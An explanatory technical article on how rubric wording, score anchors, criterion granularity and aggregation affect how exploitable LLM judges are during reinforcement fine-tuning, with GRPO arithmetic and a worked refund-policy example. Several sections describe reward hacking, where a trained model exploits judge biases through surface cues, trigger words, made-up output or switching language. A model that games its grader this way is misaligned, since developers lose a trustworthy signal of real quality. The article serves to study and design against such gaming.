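# How rubric wording, score anchors and criterion granularity affect the exploitability of model judges

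## How a customer's rubric becomes a training reward

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to a particular task. Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, trains a model to imitate correct answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, and each one receives a numeric score. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For arithmetic or computer code, a short program can often compute the score. No such program exists for a reply to an annoyed customer or an explanation of a diagnosis, so developers often have a second language model score these answers, following instructions the developers write.

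The *rubric* is the instructions for scoring an answer, which can be one sentence or a long list of requirements with points attached. The *judge* is the language model that reads the rubric and an answer and returns a score. The *policy* is the model in training. Commercial fine-tuning services bundle the judge, its prompt, the permitted score range and any formula into one object called the *grader*.

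Training uses only the grader's score. If a certain kind of poor answer scores highly, the policy will drift towards writing it, and nothing in the training loop corrects this. A judge's *exploitability* is how much changes that do not improve an answer can raise its score. It depends partly on the judge model and partly on how the customer wrote the rubric: whether it asks for one overall rating or separate verdicts, whether it describes what an answer worth 3 or 8 looks like, and how separate verdicts combine into one reward.

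### From sampled answers to new weights

The customer first uploads a file of prompts, usually with extra fields such as a reference answer for the grader. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to its hosted service, describes what happens next. For each prompt, the platform samples several responses from the policy, scores each one with the grader, and applies a policy-gradient update, a small change to the weights that makes high-scoring text more probable and low-scoring text less so. It repeats this until the data runs out or the customer stops the job. OpenAI suggests starting with between several dozen and a few hundred examples. With several samples per prompt and more than one pass through the data, even a small job can produce thousands of judgements, more than anyone is likely to read.

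OpenAI's guide does not name its algorithm. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does: according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, its Bedrock platform uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For every prompt the policy writes a group of $n$ answers, and the grader gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$. In its standard form GRPO then computes an "advantage" for each answer,

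$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)},$$

and shifts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become likelier and answers with a negative one less likely, with a limit on how much a single step can gain from moving the policy. Suppose four answers score 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.6, the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and the update favours the last answer at the expense of the first. Some earlier methods trained an extra model to predict what reward a prompt should earn; GRPO uses the group's own average instead.

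Because each score is compared with the group's mean, a judge that overscores every answer by the same amount does no damage. But if the judge in the example wrongly gives the second answer 1.0, the mean rises to 0.7, which changes the training signal for all four answers. The third answer, correctly scored at 0.6, now falls below the mean and becomes less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the differences from the mean are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The services' entry conditions fit this. OpenAI warns that the method is no use for a model that already scores at the minimum or maximum, and AWS recommends supervised fine-tuning first where rewards are at 0 percent and doubts the need for training where they exceed 95 percent.

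### What the customer configures

OpenAI's *Graders* describes `score_model`, a grader that prompts a language model and gets a number back. The customer sets a name, a judge model, a score range, a pass threshold and sampling settings such as temperature or reasoning effort. The rubric goes in the `input` field, which is a list of chat messages.

That text is a template, and the service replaces each variable name in double curly braces with a value before sending the prompt to the judge. Values for variables that begin with `item` come from the customer's data file (`item.reference_answer`, for instance). Values for those that begin with `sample` come from the policy's new output (`sample.output_text`), so the policy generates part of the judge's prompt. The same rubric can score every answer in the job, while the reference material changes from prompt to prompt.

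The judge replies in a fixed format with two fields. `result` holds the number that becomes the reward. `steps` holds a list of reasoning steps, each with a description and a conclusion, so the judge can reason before scoring. A rubric can refer to these fields by name, for example to specify what the judge should write in a conclusion.

Two small rules govern what happens to the number. The service truncates any result to the range that the customer set, and it records 0 for any output that is not numeric. Both can interact badly with a carelessly written rubric. If the prompt asks for a rating from 0 to 10 but the range still stands at 0 to 1, as in OpenAI's sample code, then a 2 and a 9 both turn into 1 and the group loses most of its information. OpenAI also suggests that a prompt may tell the judge to return −1.0 when some condition fails. With a range of 0 to 1, that penalty shrinks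 to a plain 0. With a range of −1 to 1 the penalty survives, but then an answer that somehow provokes non-numeric output gets 0 and outranks one that the judge properly disqualified. (The fixed reply format presumably makes such output rare.)

A *multigrader* combines several graders, but it can't contain another multigrader. The customer names each sub-grader and writes a formula over the names in a field called `calculate_output`. The formula may use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, and the functions `min`, `max`, `abs`, `floor`, `ceil`, `exp`, `sqrt` and `log`. It can't use "if", but it can still express strict rules. For example, if each sub-grader returns 0 or 1, the product or `min` of their scores is 1 only when every score is 1. The rule that turns several verdicts into one reward is the rubric's *aggregation*.

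OpenAI gives the example of a model trained to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. The model must return a label (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation. An exact string comparison checks the label. A judge scores the explanation using a prompt that describes five levels, from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.25, and includes sample answers with their scores. The reward is `0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation`, so a wrong label with an explanation that the judge rates at 1.0 still earns 0.5. If the formula multiplied the two scores, the same answer would earn 0. The scale of each score also affects the reward. If a customer adds a 0–10 rating to a 0–1 check without first dividing the rating by 10, the rating can change the total by ten times as much as the check can.

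### A running example

In this invented example, an online shop refunds purchases up to 30 days after delivery. From day 31 to day 60 it offers store credit for the full price, and its staff may not make exceptions. A customer writes on day 41 to ask for a refund. The shop wants to train a model to answer such messages, and it tries four rubrics. All four grading prompts contain the policy and the customer's message, and they differ only in the grading instructions.

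The **vague rating** is one sentence: "Rate how good and professional this reply is, from 0 to 10." The judge gives a *holistic score*, a single score for the whole reply without separate verdicts.

The **anchored scale** keeps the sentence and the range, and adds descriptions or examples of certain scores, called *score anchors*.

- 10: refuses the refund, gives the 30-day deadline as the reason, offers store credit and explains how to claim it.
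- 7: refuses the refund and offers store credit, but leaves out the reason or the way to claim.
- 4: refuses the refund and offers nothing in its place.
- 2: leaves it unclear whether the customer will get the money back.
- 0: promises a refund, or invents a rule that the shop does not have.

The **equal checklist** has ten *criteria*, requirements for the reply that the judge marks yes or no separately. The reward is the number of yes verdicts divided by ten. The **weighted checklist** uses the same ten criteria, but some are worth more points than others. The points total 20, and the reward is the points earned divided by 20.

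| Criterion: the reply … | Equal checklist | Weighted checklist |
|---|---|---|
| greets the customer politely | 1 | 1 |
| acknowledges the customer's disappointment | 1 | 1 |
| states that the shop cannot refund the money | 1 | 5 |
| gives the 30-day deadline as the reason | 1 | 2 |
| offers store credit for the full price | 1 | 3 |
| explains how to claim the credit | 1 | 1 |
| states that the credit offer ends on day 60 | 1 | 1 |
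| promises nothing that the policy rules out | 1 | 4 |
| stays under 150 words | 1 | 1 |
| closes with an offer of further help | 1 | 1 |

The four rubrics differ in *granularity*, or how finely they divide quality. The checklists are finer than the two scales, but they could be made finer or coarser. For example, merging "states that the shop cannot refund the money" with "gives the 30-day deadline as the reason" would make a checklist coarser by creating a *compound criterion*, which is met only if both parts are true.

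A customer can put either checklist into a service like OpenAI's in two ways. The first is to write ten graders and have the multigrader's formula add up their scores, which requires ten judge calls for every sampled reply. The second is to list all ten criteria in one prompt and have the judge add up the points and put the total in `result`. This requires only one call per reply, but the formula receives only the total, not the separate verdicts, and any mistake in the judge's addition carries over into the reward.

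Now suppose the model being trained writes: "I completely understand how frustrating this is. I've made a one-time exception, and your refund is on its way!" The shop's own staff would reject this reply because it gives away money against the rules. If the judge rates it 9 on the vague rating, or answers yes to "promises nothing that the policy rules out", that is a *false positive*, meaning credit that experts, or a stronger panel of reference judges, would refuse. False positives are the dangerous kind of error in training because the model can keep earning that credit.

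A *false negative* occurs when the judge withholds credit that experts would give. Another reply might read, "Your return period closed eleven days ago, so what I can do today is put the full price on your account as store credit." Staff would accept this as a polite refusal, but a judge that applies the criterion "states that the shop cannot refund the money" literally might still answer no, because the reply never says so in those words. If this happened often enough, training would push the policy towards a stock phrase, which is also undesirable.

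A judge may also give the same reply a 6 one time and an 8 the next, which is called *judge variance*. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes model graders as "flexible but nondeterministic". Random errors of this kind tend to average out over many samples, unlike a consistent false positive. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it can turn a small random difference in scores into a large advantage. If four equally good replies score 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, the last one gets an advantage of about 1.73, which is larger than the best answer's advantage in the earlier example, where the scores were further apart.

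*Surface cues* are features such as length, formatting or a confident tone that can raise a score without raising quality. In the refund case, the sympathetic opening and the exclamation mark may be surface cues. A polite tone is part of what the shop wants, so some credit for it is fair. It becomes a problem if warmth raises the vague rating of a reply that gets the refund wrong, because the policy can easily produce warm phrases on every prompt.

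A rubric is *brittle* if it leads a judge to reject good answers that come in an unexpected form, such as the implied refusal above, or if the verdicts change when someone paraphrases the rubric or gives it to another judge. For example, the same reply might fail under "states that the shop cannot refund the money" but pass under "makes clear that no refund will follow", even though both criteria are meant to test the same thing.

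### Where the services stand in December 2026

OpenAI's service, the best documented of the group, is closing in stages, according to the company's *Deprecations*. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On July 2, it stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting them from everyone else. It scheduled o4-mini, the only model its guide lists for reinforcement fine-tuning, and customers' fine-tuned versions of it to shut down on October 23, 2026. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests it was retired as planned.

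OpenAI is also shutting down all nine models that its documentation permits as judges: four on October 23, o3 on December 11, and the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on January 14, 2027. A customer who takes a rubric elsewhere will usually have to use a different judge, so it matters in practice whether the rubric still works when the judge changes.

Microsoft's Foundry platform has nearly the same design, with the same `score_model` type and formula operators. As of June 2026, Microsoft offered reinforcement fine-tuning generally for o4-mini and by invitation for GPT-5. The platform initially offered GPT-4o and o3-mini as judges, then added three sizes of GPT-4.1 in April (Microsoft, 2026).

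According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, customers who choose the "Model as Judge" option on Amazon Bedrock pick a judge that Bedrock hosts, write instructions, and define criteria and scoring guidelines. The console turns these into a function that runs during training. Customers who write the function themselves return one aggregate score and a list of named metrics, and they can use any aggregation rule that they can express in code. Bedrock's trainable models include Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from OpenAI and Qwen, which AWS added later and announced in *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). SageMaker AI, another AWS product, also offers reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In June, AWS extended it to agents, with rewards for a whole sequence of decisions (*Amazon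 SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization*, 2026).

Other companies rent out the training infrastructure and leave the rest to the customer. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes Tinker, a service for which the customer supplies the code, the loss and the rewards. Together AI offers a similar arrangement for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi (*Together Post-Training*). Customers can use a rubric with these services too, but they have to write the code that calls the judge, parses its output and decides what reward to assign when a score is missing.

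## What the arithmetic of scoring implies

Some of what a rubric will do in training follows from the scoring formulas alone, before anyone has run a judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score as a sum of three terms. In simplified notation, answer $i$ receives

$$r_i = u_i + b_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

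where $u_i$ is the answer's true quality, $b_i$ is *bias*, meaning error that depends on features of the answer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is *noise*, meaning error unrelated to any feature. They define reward hacking as a state in which the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stalls or falls.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

GRPO, the training method described above, starts by subtracting the group's mean from each score:

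$$r_i - \bar r = (u_i - \bar u) + (b_i - \bar b) + (\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon).$$

As before, any error shared by all the answers in a group cancels out, leaving only the bias that differs between them.

In the online shop example, suppose half of the sampled replies contain an exclamation mark, the mark is unrelated to quality, and the judge scores replies that contain one 0.02 higher. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, five times the size of the bias. In one group of eight, the average noise in the four replies with the mark will typically differ by about 0.07 from the average noise in the other four, which hides the bias. That typical difference shrinks to about 0.007 over 800 replies and about 0.002 over 8,000, while the bias stays at 0.02.

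So noise pushes the policy towards exclamation marks on one step and away from them on the next, and the pushes mostly cancel. The bias pushes the same way every time a group contains some replies with the mark and some without. It stops pushing once nearly every reply has one, but by then nothing in the reward pushes back. (Wang and colleagues planted biases of this kind in a judge, and the policy exploited them in six of eight runs.)

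This argument holds only if each training step is small, because an unlucky large step early on can change what the policy samples afterwards. The cue must also appear in some samples, since training cannot reinforce a phrase that the policy never writes. Finally, the score must be the sum of the three terms, which fails at the ends of the score range. If the service caps scores at 1, noise can lower the score of a perfect answer but can't raise it.

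For a judge that returns only yes or no, the same reasoning gives a single number. Let FP be the false-positive rate among bad answers and FN the false-negative rate among good ones. The average reward is then FP for bad answers and 1 − FN for good ones, a difference of

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN}.$$

Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, that the signal left after subtracting the group mean is scaled by $J$. With 10 percent false positives and 5 percent false negatives, $J$ is 0.85. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) used a model of GRPO to show that a faulty judge slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, as long as $J$ stays above zero.

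This reassuring result has limits even for purely random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors also lower final accuracy when the number of training steps is fixed or when a penalty keeps the policy close to the original model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of its rewards were flipped, even though $J$ was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicted only slower progress.

The more serious limit for rubrics is the assumption that every bad answer is equally likely to be wrongly accepted. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke this assumption in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on long sums with a checker that was exact except for a planted fault, such as accepting any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and its accuracy plateaued below that of a run with an exact checker.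 When the word was "python", the model wrote code-like text with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Random errors at rates of 20 and 50 percent mostly delayed learning.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker to measure how much better or worse answers containing a trigger were than the rest of their group. They call the average the trigger's *conditional advantage*. A common trigger leads to a plateau if it tends to accompany good work and to collapse if it tends to accompany bad work. A false-positive rate measured before training doesn't show how common a trigger is or which kind of work it accompanies, so two rubrics with the same error rate on a test set can train very different policies.

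*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve language models each score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times. Differences in overall harshness between judges made up 16.7 percent of the variance in scores, but these would largely cancel in training, where one judge scores the whole group. Differences between repeated readings by the same judge made up 7.8 percent, and averaging several readings reduces these. Stable disagreements about particular essays made up 14.3 percent, and repeated readings cannot remove them. It is unclear how much of that 14.3 percent would act as bias, because a judge's unusual score for one essay does little lasting harm unless it depends on a feature that the policy can reproduce.

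### Groups of equally good answers

GRPO's second operation, dividing by the group's standard deviation, removes the scale of the scores. In the earlier group of three replies at 0.7 and one at 0.8, the higher-scoring reply would still have had an advantage of about 1.73 if it had scored 0.71.

Without bias, and with noise of variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the scores in a group is roughly $\operatorname{Var}(u) + \tau^2$, as derived in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). Suppose again that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. In a group whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, quality accounts for 80 percent of the variance. If the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.05, the share is 20 percent, and if all the answers are equally good, it is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores gives all three groups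 the same spread, so the third group changes the weights about as much as the first, even though its score differences are entirely noise.

In less extreme cases, noise still often gives an answer's advantage the wrong sign. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) proves a result for independent, normally distributed errors. It implies that in a group of eight with noise of 0.1, an answer whose true quality is 0.05 above the group's average will receive a negative advantage about 30 percent of the time.

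The division also enlarges small biases, which, unlike pure noise, favour a particular direction. If true quality varies by 0.2 within the group, the 0.02 bonus for exclamation marks gives replies with the mark an average lead of about 0.09 in advantage. If all the replies are equally good, the lead is about 0.20, and if the noise is also only 0.01, it rises to about 1.4. A less noisy judge with the same bias therefore pushes the policy harder towards the cue. Groups of similarly good replies become more common late in training, when most samples are good, which is one reason to suspect that errors among the best answers matter most.

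Dr. GRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, while DAPO keeps it but skips groups whose standard deviation is exactly zero, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). DAPO therefore still includes groups where judge noise produces a small spread. Omitting the division has some experimental support. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, it raised a trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 57.0 to 61.2 percent. The rewards there came from a trained scoring model with no written rubric, so the gain may not be the same size with a judge that uses one.

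### One verdict or ten

Suppose the policy returns an empty reply, and the judge wrongly answers yes to any question about it 10 percent of the time. With one yes/no verdict, the reply receives a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.10, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.30$. With ten equally weighted criteria, each contributes 0.01 on average, so the average reward is still 0.10. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation falls to $0.30/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.095.

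Splitting a criterion reduces the noise in the policy's rewards but does not change the average undeserved credit. Under a single verdict, one empty reply in ten gets full marks, while under ten criteria, fewer than one in 500 scores even 0.5. An honest but flawed reply that meets six of the ten criteria will therefore nearly always outrank an empty one. Under a single strict verdict, the same reply may get 0 and lose to an empty reply that the judge passed by mistake.

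The calculation assumes that the error rate stays at 10 percent after the split, which may not hold. A narrow factual question may be easier to judge than a broad one, in which case splitting also lowers bias, but only an experiment can show whether this happens. A checklist can also give undeserved credit even when the judge makes no errors. In the shop's checklist, an empty reply meets the criteria "stays under 150 words" and "promises nothing that the policy rules out", so a perfect judge would give it 0.20 on the equal checklist and 0.25 on the weighted one.

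Independence is the weakest assumption. One judge model reads one answer, and whatever fools it on the first criterion may well fool it on the fourth. If any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average over $m$ criteria with false-positive rate $f$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{m}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)},$$

and the criteria carry only as much independent evidence as $m / (1+(m-1)\rho)$ separate verdicts. With $\rho = 1$ the ten criteria err together and the standard deviation is back at 0.30.

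Research on panels of judges gives a rough idea of how correlated errors might be across checklist items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 between nine models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5. These figures are only a guide, because both papers studied several models answering the same question, while a checklist has one model answering different questions.

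Sunkavalli's essays are closer to the checklist case because each judge gave every essay five sub-scores. Sub-scores from a single call were still correlated after a statistical model removed the effect of the essays' overall quality. Educational researchers call this a *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences separate ratings. Scoring each aspect in its own call cut the median correlation among the cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16. If false positives on a ten-item checklist had the same correlations, ten criteria in one prompt would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent verdicts, and ten separate calls to about 4.1. The standard deviation for the empty reply would fall from 0.18 to 0.15, still well above the ideal 0.095. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites halo effects as the reason for using one call per criterion in its main runs. Putting all ten criteria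 in one prompt saves nine calls but probably loses some of the benefit of splitting.

The finer scale also interacts with GRPO's division. If seven replies in a group of eight meet six criteria and the eighth meets seven, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.65. It would get the same advantage if it scored 1 and the rest scored 0, so one verdict, possibly mistaken, counts as much as the difference between complete success and complete failure. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves more generally that when rewards are averaged over $n$ votes, the division can amplify a single vote up to $n$ times. It describes this as the worst case, not a typical outcome.

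### What a missed criterion costs

Unlike the criteria considered so far, those in the shop's checklist differ in importance, and adding up their scores hides this. Imagine two replies on day 41. The first is friendly, refuses the refund, explains the store credit and meets every other criterion except one, because it promises an exception next time, which the shop forbids. The second is correct but blunt, with no greeting, sympathy or offer of further help.

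| | Equal checklist | Weighted checklist | All ten must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, with a forbidden promise | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Blunt and correct | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0 |

A perfect judge would give these scores. Under the equal checklist, training favours the reply that breaks the rules. The weights reverse the order here, but a heavy weight has a milder form of the same weakness, because a reply that makes the forbidden promise loses four points and a policy can make those up elsewhere. A decisive criterion is guaranteed to outweigh any combination of the others only if its weight exceeds their sum, and only one criterion in a rubric can have such a weight.

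*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which proposes a method called ProRubric, contains a more general form of this argument. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the judge finds that criterion $i$ holds and 0 otherwise, let $w_i$ be its weight, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy satisfies it. Leaving aside penalty criteria and truncation, the weighted sum and its average sensitivity to $p_i$ are

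$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The reward for meeting a criterion is fixed, regardless of how hard the criterion is or how good the rest of the answer is. Training also depends on how easily the model being trained can raise $p_i$. A model can already write a polite closing line but may rarely apply a refund policy correctly. If each adds a tenth of the reward, the closing line improves first, and the score may keep rising without the model ever learning the harder skill. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the reward favours this *compensation* but does not prove that every optimizer will produce it.

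ProRubric sorts the criteria into a few groups $I_1, \dots, I_K$, and a group earns its combined weight $W_k$ only if everything in it holds:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\tilde R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j.$$

Meeting a criterion now raises the expected score in proportion to the chance that the policy meets the rest of the group. If all ten of the shop's criteria formed one group and the policy met each of the other nine half the time, increasing its chance of meeting the tenth would raise the expected score at a rate of about 0.002, compared with 0.1 under the sum. If it met each of the others 90 percent of the time, the rate would be 0.39. The joint rule rewards improvement on the tenth criterion more than the sum does only once the policy meets each of the others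 more than about 77 percent of the time. This reduces the reward for meeting isolated easy criteria, but it also gives a weak policy little reward for its first steps towards a good answer.

The second formula assumes that the policy satisfies each criterion independently of the others. In practice, a careful answer tends to meet many criteria at once, so answers satisfy whole groups more often than the product suggests. The reward is still a sum across groups, so a policy can still make up for a failed group by completing the others.

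ProRubric checked these incentives without training anything. It edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured the change in average reward, first with the criteria added up and then with the same criteria grouped, their wording unchanged. A harmless paraphrase moved either reward by about one point.

| Edit to the answer | Criteria added up | Criteria grouped |
|---|---|---|
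| Names a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Adds an unneeded high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Deletes the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 |

Grouping removes the reward for name-dropping, as the formula predicts. It barely changes the penalty for deleting the recommendation, which the formula can also explain. A group that usually fails for some other reason earns little credit, so failing its most important criterion as well lowers the expected score only slightly.

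### The price of strictness

When a reply must meet every criterion to get credit, the judge can wrongly reject a correct reply on any one of them. If there are four criteria and the judge independently makes this error on each 5 percent of the time, a correct reply passes all four with probability $0.95^4 \approx 0.815$, so about 18.5 percent of correct replies get no credit. With ten criteria, about 40 percent get none. To keep total wrongful rejections at 5 percent with four criteria, the error rate on each would have to be about 1.3 percent.

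These figures again assume independent errors, which is pessimistic here. The total is 5 percent if the judge makes all four mistakes on the same replies, and 20 percent if it never makes two on the same reply. A halo effect therefore makes averaging over a long checklist less useful, but it lowers the total error when every part must hold. The calculation also assumes that the judge returns four verdicts and a formula multiplies them together. If a customer writes the four parts as one compound criterion and the judge returns one verdict, nobody can compute that verdict's error rate from the parts.

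The joint rule reduces false positives on near misses less than it might seem. Suppose a reply fails one of the four parts, and the judge misses that failure 10 percent of the time and correctly passes each of the other parts 95 percent of the time. The reply still passes the joint rule with probability $0.10 \times 0.95^3$, or 8.6 percent. The main benefit is that the near miss usually gets 0 instead of most of the credit. With four equal criteria added up, a correct reply averages 0.95 and the near miss about 0.74, a gap of 0.21. Under the joint rule, the averages are 0.81 and 0.09, a gap of 0.73. All-or-nothing scores are also noisier, so relative to the noise the gap grows only from about 1.8 to 2.2 standard deviations.

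Wrong rejections mostly slow training down if they are random, but if they depend on an answer's form, they bias the policy away from that form. In the most extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and one of the two models learned to answer in Chinese. The stock refusal phrase in the shop example would be a milder case of the same bias.

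An all-must-hold rule can also leave the policy without a training signal. If the policy meets the full condition on only 5 percent of attempts, 66 percent of groups of eight will contain eight identical scores and produce no update. ProRubric reports something close to this when all of a medical rubric's criteria were merged into a single dimension: rewards were identical within about two thirds of the groups. Its standard method uses two to five dimensions per prompt, so an answer that completes one part of the task can still outscore an answer that completes none.

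## Experiments on score scales and anchors

The formulas above take a judge's error rates as given. To test whether the scale affects those errors, researchers have a judge score the same answers more than once, changing only the scale or its descriptions, and compare the scores with human ratings. They don't train a model on the scores, so the experiments need less compute and the effect of each change is easier to see.

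Researchers designing scales for people to use faced the same choices long before language models existed. In 1932 Rensis Likert published a method for measuring attitudes that attached words such as "strongly approve" to the points of a scale. In 1963 the psychologists Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall published a scale for rating nurses that marked the points with examples of behaviour instead. They kept an example only if a second group matched it to the quality it was supposed to illustrate. Personnel researchers call this a behaviourally anchored rating scale, and the online shop's anchored scale is a simple version of one. Other researchers studied the number of points, including John Dawes, who compared 5-, 7- and 10-point scales in 2008.

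### The range of the scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the same 150 items on all three scales. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, included pairs of sentences to rate for similarity, news summaries and chatbot replies. The students waited about a week between scales so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier scores.

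The measure of agreement was the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC. It divides the variation in scores into three parts: differences between items, differences in how generous the raters are overall, and remaining disagreements about particular items. The coefficient is the share that comes from the items:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}.$$

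If all raters give identical scores, the ICC is 1. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater consistently scores higher than another. Suppose people score five answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.83. For the main comparison, Li, Zhao and colleagues treated the students' average as one rater and the judges' average as the other.

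| Scale | ICC between students and judges | Average gap, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale also did best on four of the six benchmarks. On sentence similarity, 0–100 did better (0.928, against 0.905 for 0–5). On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, 0–10 did best (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5). MT-Bench is the closest of the six to the replies a fine-tuning customer would grade, so that exception matters. The best scale also varied by judge. Mistral-7B, the smallest, agreed best with the students on 0–100. With only 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

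The poor result for 0–10 may come more from the students than from the judges. The judges agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales, while the students agreed with one another least. Most of the students' drop came from the six men, whose agreement fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10. The women's agreement barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.932. Switching a judge from 0–10 to 0–5 therefore might not make it more accurate.

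Because Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractional scores, they tested the range of the scale and not the number of steps. A rater could express the same opinion as 3.5 out of 5 or 7 out of 10. Most of their prompts also listed things to consider without describing any score, which makes them more like the shop's vague rating than its anchored scale. (The MT-Bench prompt did label bands of scores, from "Poor" to "Excellent".)

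Some errors that do little harm in training also lower the ICC. On the news summaries, the judges' scores correlated fairly well with the students', but the ICC on the 0–5 scale was only 0.582 because differences in average score and spread also reduce it. GRPO removes both differences when it computes advantages. A measure of how well the judge orders several answers to the same prompt would be more useful for choosing a training scale.

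In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found a small advantage for finer scales. The judges rated about 500 sentences for positivity and about 500 for toxicity. After all scores were converted to the human raters' 1–7 scale, the average error per sentence was 0.44 points when judges used 0–1 with decimals or whole numbers from 0 to 100, and 0.55 when they used whole numbers from 1 to 7 or from −3 to 3.

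Rounding probably explains part of this gap. The target for each sentence was the average of at least ten people's ratings, so it could be a fraction such as 4.5. A judge limited to whole numbers would miss that target by half a point even if it judged the sentence perfectly.

Judges using the −3 to 3 scale rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, and 0.76 points too high in the worst combination of judge and prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the judges treated 0 as "neutral", although a harmless sentence should get −3 on this scale. Among the other scales, switching from one to another moved a judge's average toxicity score by only 0.07 points. The same problem might arise if a customer allows scores down to −1 for disqualified replies, unless the rubric explains what 0 means.

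Here too, no scale suited every judge. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three of the ten judges on both seven-point scales but in the bottom three on the 0–100 scale. A customer who has to change judges should therefore retest the scale.

### Describing the levels

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested score anchors more directly. It used BiGGen Bench, a collection of open-ended tasks, each with its own handwritten criterion, descriptions of what earns each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer worth 5. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored each answer five times. The table gives the correlation between the average of those scores and human scores for prompts containing different parts of this material.

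| Material in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion, level descriptions and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criterion and level descriptions | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| None of these | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Without the criterion and descriptions, the judges received a general instruction to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, which is close to the shop's vague rating. Their scores agreed less well with people's, especially when there was no reference answer either. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the anchors, because it removes the criterion along with them.

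A further test kept the criterion and removed only some of the level descriptions. On this benchmark, describing just scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five.

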